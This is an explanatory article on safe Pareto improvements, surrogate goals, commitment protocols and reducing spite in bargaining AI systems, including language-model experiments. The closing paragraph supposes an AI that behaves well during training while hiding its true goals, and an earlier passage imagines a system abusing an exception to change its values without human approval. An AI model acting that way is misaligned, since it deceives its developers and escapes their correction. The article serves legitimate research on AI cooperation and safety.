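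## Ways to make failed threats less harmful

How much harm a failed threat causes depends on when the commitment became binding, what the agent committed to doing, and how much the agent wants to do it. Researchers have proposed ways of changing each of these.

### Waiting before a commitment binds

When Ruth and Sam each lock in a demand for 60 before hearing of the other's, both get nothing, even though either would have given way. Each could add a condition cancelling their demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) that an agent known to back down like this invites others to demand more, so each may prefer to leave the condition out.

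The proposed Boomerang protocol lets only the later of two committed agents back down. It needs a registry that records the time of every commitment, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent can withdraw it. The name comes from a version of the game of Chicken in which the steering wheel a driver throws out comes back to her, giving her one last chance to catch it.

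Suppose the period is an hour. Ruth registers her demand at 9:00, and Sam, who hasn't heard about it, registers his at 9:05. Before her hour is up, Ruth has to file a final decision, encrypted so that nobody can read it yet, which she can't change afterward. She decides to stand by her demand. Sam's hour ends after hers, so the rules allow his decision to depend on hers, and he files to withdraw if she stands firm. When both periods are over, they reveal what they filed. Ruth's demand becomes binding, Sam's lapses, and she gets 60 and he gets 40.

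They can also use the hour to notice a conflict that wasn't obvious, or to find something better for both. Sam could offer Ruth a deal that she prefers to her 60, and an extra rule lets her withdraw on the condition that he goes through with the deal.

The decisions have to stay secret. Otherwise Ruth would announce at 9:01 that she was going to stand firm, and she and Sam would race to make that announcement instead. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns her decision early cancel her commitment, which gives her a good reason not to tell Sam. Secrecy doesn't entirely prevent a new race, because filing within seconds suggests that an agent has no intention of withdrawing, so agents may hurry to file. To prevent this, the registry could refuse to accept decisions until part of the hour has passed. The protocol also doesn't yet stop Ruth from paying a trusted go-between to file her decision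 and keep the key, and then telling everyone what she decided.

Ruth gets the larger share only because she registered five minutes earlier, so agents still have a reason to commit before they know much. The protocol makes this first race less likely to end in disaster, but Sam could still refuse to withdraw, perhaps to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

A bigger problem is that agents can bind themselves outside the registry. If Ruth writes a program that commits her immediately, she doesn't get the registry's hour to reconsider. Supporters hope that once most agents use the registry, they will penalise commitments made elsewhere. They also hope that agents will accept the registry more readily before they know who would win a race. But penalising someone is a burden, and each agent would rather leave it to the others. The protocol therefore seems most useful where one institution already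 controls the means of making commitments, and least useful between hostile states.

### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that does this whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who don't know how the representatives bargaining for them, such as computer programs, will behave. The people change their representatives' instructions so that each possible outcome is replaced by one at least as good for everybody.

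An agent can make failed threats less harmful by giving its representative or successor a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten this new goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

In the example with A and B, A demands something worth 10 and threatens to do 40 of harm at a cost of 5 to itself. Suppose B has a program bargain on its behalf, and designs the program to treat A burning 5 of A's own money as exactly as bad as A doing the harm. A can now threaten to burn 5 instead, and the program will give in 80 per cent of the time, just as it would to the original threat.

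| | A, with either threat | B, if A threatens harm | B, if A threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The program gives in** | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| **The program refuses and A carries out the threat** | −5 | −40 | 0 |
| **Average** | +7 | −16 | −8 |

A does as well as before, while B's average loss falls by half. When a threat fails, A and B now lose 5 in total instead of 45.

Since both threats are worth 7 to A, it has no reason to switch to the harmless one. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the new threat slightly cheaper for A. If the program responds to A burning 4.5 as it would to the original threat, the new threat is worth 7.1 to A. A may need a larger discount if it suspects a trick. If A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the program secretly ignores burnt money, it expects the program to give in only 76 per cent of the time. A will then switch only if it has to burn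 less than 2.5.

Two agents can also agree to simulate a conflict instead of fighting it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who hold a lottery for territory instead of going to war over it. Each party's chance of getting the territory is its chance of winning the war. Suppose Ruth and Sam would be equally likely to win a war over land worth 100, but the fighting would ruin 60 of it. The war is worth 20 to each of them on average, while tossing a coin for the undamaged land is worth 50. They have to agree on the odds, and the loser has to hand over the land despite still having an intact army.

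### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant or to burn the same amount. A model with the surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

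The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. A third method split the task into steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the new version without seeing the original. This kept it from reasoning that burnt money would do the user no real harm.

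Fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the model's usual responses to threats much better than simple instructions did. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. An example of a side effect would be a model campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Simple instructions changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and by over 10 when they couldn't.

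These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the researchers could test it with the three-step method on only 55 of the scenarios. The researchers also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The results show that developers can get models to respond correctly to harmless threats, but not that someone making threats would trust the model enough to use harmless ones.

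### When agents would agree to an improvement

Agents may reject an improvement that would benefit all of them because each fears that accepting it will weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem using programs that read each other's code. In their example, two people ask AI assistants to arrange a meeting, and each prefers a different time. Meeting at one person's preferred time is worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to either. If each person expects the other to yield, both may tell their assistants to insist on their preferred times, and no meeting happens.

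A renegotiation program makes the same demand but adds a fallback. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates, then works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If the result would be wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they act as they would have without the fallback. The two assistants could still insist on their preferred times, but they would meet at the third time rather than not at all.

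DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, assuming the players are certain that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. But the players may still insist on different improvements. For example, each assistant might propose only its own user's preferred time as the fallback.

A program can partly avoid this by listing several outcomes it would accept and adjusting the list to the other program. With some further assumptions about what players expect, each will be willing to use a program that guarantees everyone at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no one can do better without someone else doing worse.) In the meeting example, this guarantees each person only 1, the same as if they had given way completely, but such a guarantee would be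 very valuable if the alternative were a devastating war.

The proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently and can verify exactly how each program would respond to any other. DiGiovanni wants to find out how far these assumptions can be relaxed. One worry is that agents may respond to crude facts about each other, such as whether someone uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder against anyone who does. Another is that very aggressive opponents could exploit the 2024 program, because it offers its fallback even to them. If A were sure of getting 0 instead of −5 after a refusal, it would gain by threatening B however unlikely B was to give in. DiGiovanni thinks making the fallback conditional on the other side's behaviour should solve this, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

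Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that don't require anyone to inspect a program. They study promises that outsiders can check afterwards from the players' actions and that courts might be able to enforce. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

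The countries agree to write down their choices instead of acting on them, and to let the written choices determine what they do. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", they hold a lottery over who controls the whole seaway, which is worth 5 on average to the country that wrote "navy" and 2 to the other. If both write "announcement", they hold a different lottery worth 3.2 to each. If both write "navy", they leave it to chance whether they fight or share control. Every result is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces, but each country faces the same kind of choice as before.

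This argument assumes that players ignore any option that is worse than another option no matter what the other players do, and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a computer can efficiently determine whether an improvement of this kind exists. They find that it is much harder to determine whether players could improve a game just by promising not to use certain options. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), they let players pay each other, burn money or sell outsiders a stake in the result. These additions, especially the payments, made improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

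### When softer failures lead to more of them

If players do change their behaviour, making conflict less harmful can leave everyone worse off. In the earlier example, Ruth and Sam got nothing if both demanded 60, so each committed one time in five and got 48 on average. If they agree that a clash will leave each with 30, committing becomes less risky, and in the mixed equilibrium each commits half the time. They then clash in 25 per cent of meetings instead of 4 per cent, and each gets 45 on average. If they had kept committing one time in five, the same agreement would have raised their average to 49.2.

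Other agents therefore have good reason to ask whether an improvement will raise the demands they face. DiGiovanni discusses a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. If Ruth meets this condition, Sam can agree to make a clash less harmful without worrying that his agreement will make her demand more.

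Participation independence doesn't prevent the problem in the example, though. Ruth and Sam choose at the same time, and Ruth expects Sam to agree to the improvement, so she commits half the time whether or not he has agreed. A stricter condition, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, requires her to make the demands she would have made if she had known from the start that he wouldn't take part. She would then commit only one time in five. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need to meet the stricter condition.

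Critics of surrogate goals have raised a similar objection with a story about merchants and bandits. A merchant promises that his guards will respond to toy guns exactly as they would to real ones, and the bandits switch to toy guns. Resisting toy guns is safe, so merchants who order their guards always to resist keep more of their goods, and others copy them. These merchants technically keep the promise, because their guards would resist real guns too. But the bandits no longer get anything with toy guns, so they may go back to real ones and face guards who never surrender.

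Defenders reply that the merchant should promise more than this. He should decide how his guards would respond if only real guns existed, and follow that policy when bandits bring toy guns. Bandits should use toy guns only against merchants who make this fuller promise. A merchant with a reputation for keeping it would then do better than his competitors, because bandits would still point real guns at them. In one exchange, a critic agreed that this would work but doubted that the merchant could make such a promise. Once everybody knows about toy guns, it may be very hard to work out what he would have done without them, let alone prove it to a bandit. The critic thought very advanced AI systems might find this easier.

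Someone who plans to adopt a surrogate goal, even much later, could be tempted to take more risks now. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's warning against making decisions differently for twenty years because an AI system will eventually have a surrogate goal. It may be important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, because a program that already cares about the harmless threat has a reason to keep its demands moderate, while an owner who expects only harmless threats does not.

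### Commitments that rule out an improvement

An agent in a commitment race may bind itself before it has heard of safe Pareto improvements. If it has committed to fight anyone who refuses its demand, with no exceptions, it can't later agree to toss a coin instead of fighting.

Cautious developers could also rule out an improvement by mistake. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could make an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. But a system might abuse this exception, so they would have to define it very narrowly.

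The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether language models would make such mistakes. DiGiovanni plans to check whether models recommend irreversible commitments that rule out an improvement, including when a user asks for one, and whether they overlook an improvement that would clearly help. Other tests would ask models to identify safe Pareto improvements, reason about the other side's incentives, and gather information before a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with conversations and move to more realistic negotiations, possibly including Project Kahn, the nuclear crisis simulation.

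The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make these commitments. DiGiovanni's agenda includes only an informal finding that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though they can help with some conceptual tasks. This is concerning, but it doesn't measure how often a model would make a harmful commitment. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from today's.

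### Making agents less spiteful

Harmless threats appeal less to a spiteful agent. Suppose A values each unit that B loses as a tenth of a unit of its own, and that carrying out the harmful threat takes 5 from A and 40 from B. If B refuses, A gets 4 units of satisfaction from B's loss, so doing the harm leaves A only 1 worse off overall. Burning 5 of its own money would leave A 5 worse off. A would therefore switch to burning money only if it had to burn less than 1. If A's spite were twice as strong, it would gain 3 by doing the harm, and would prefer that to any harmless threat that left it worse off.

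Macé and colleagues suggest several ways to make AI systems less likely to become spiteful. Developers could reward systems for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses. They could remove games like Chicken from training, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. If a system learns from people, developers could tell those people what to demonstrate and filter out examples of pointless retaliation.

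Developers might not want to prevent all punishment by a system, because punishment can deter others from exploiting the system. They would need tests that distinguish a system that punishes a thief to discourage theft from one that wants the thief to suffer. The two systems may behave identically until punishment stops being useful.

The main worry is that others will exploit a less vengeful system. Suppose a thief could gain 10 by stealing from it but would lose 40 if it retaliated. If the thief thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of retaliation, he expects to lose 12 and leaves the system alone. If training the system to be less vengeful lowers his estimate to 20 per cent, he expects to lose only 8, so he steals.

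Macé and colleagues reply that others may not notice the change or adjust to it, but this is less reassuring if agents can inspect each other closely. Surrogate goals work only when others can tell how an agent will respond to threats, and the same openness could reveal that the agent no longer wants revenge. A system might still deter theft by binding itself to a moderate punishment, but it would then have to cause some harm whenever deterrence failed.

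Macé and colleagues also argue that reducing spite is most likely to matter when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. If such a system gets a worse deal, people who don't share its goals lose little. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm.

Developers may struggle to influence the preferences of a system whose training has already gone wrong in other ways. Removing incentives for spite early in training could have a lasting effect if what a system learns then shapes its final goals. But a system that understands its training might behave well only to get through it, while keeping goals that the developers never see. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers can prevent spite in such systems, but they think some of the changes may take little enough effort to be worth trying.
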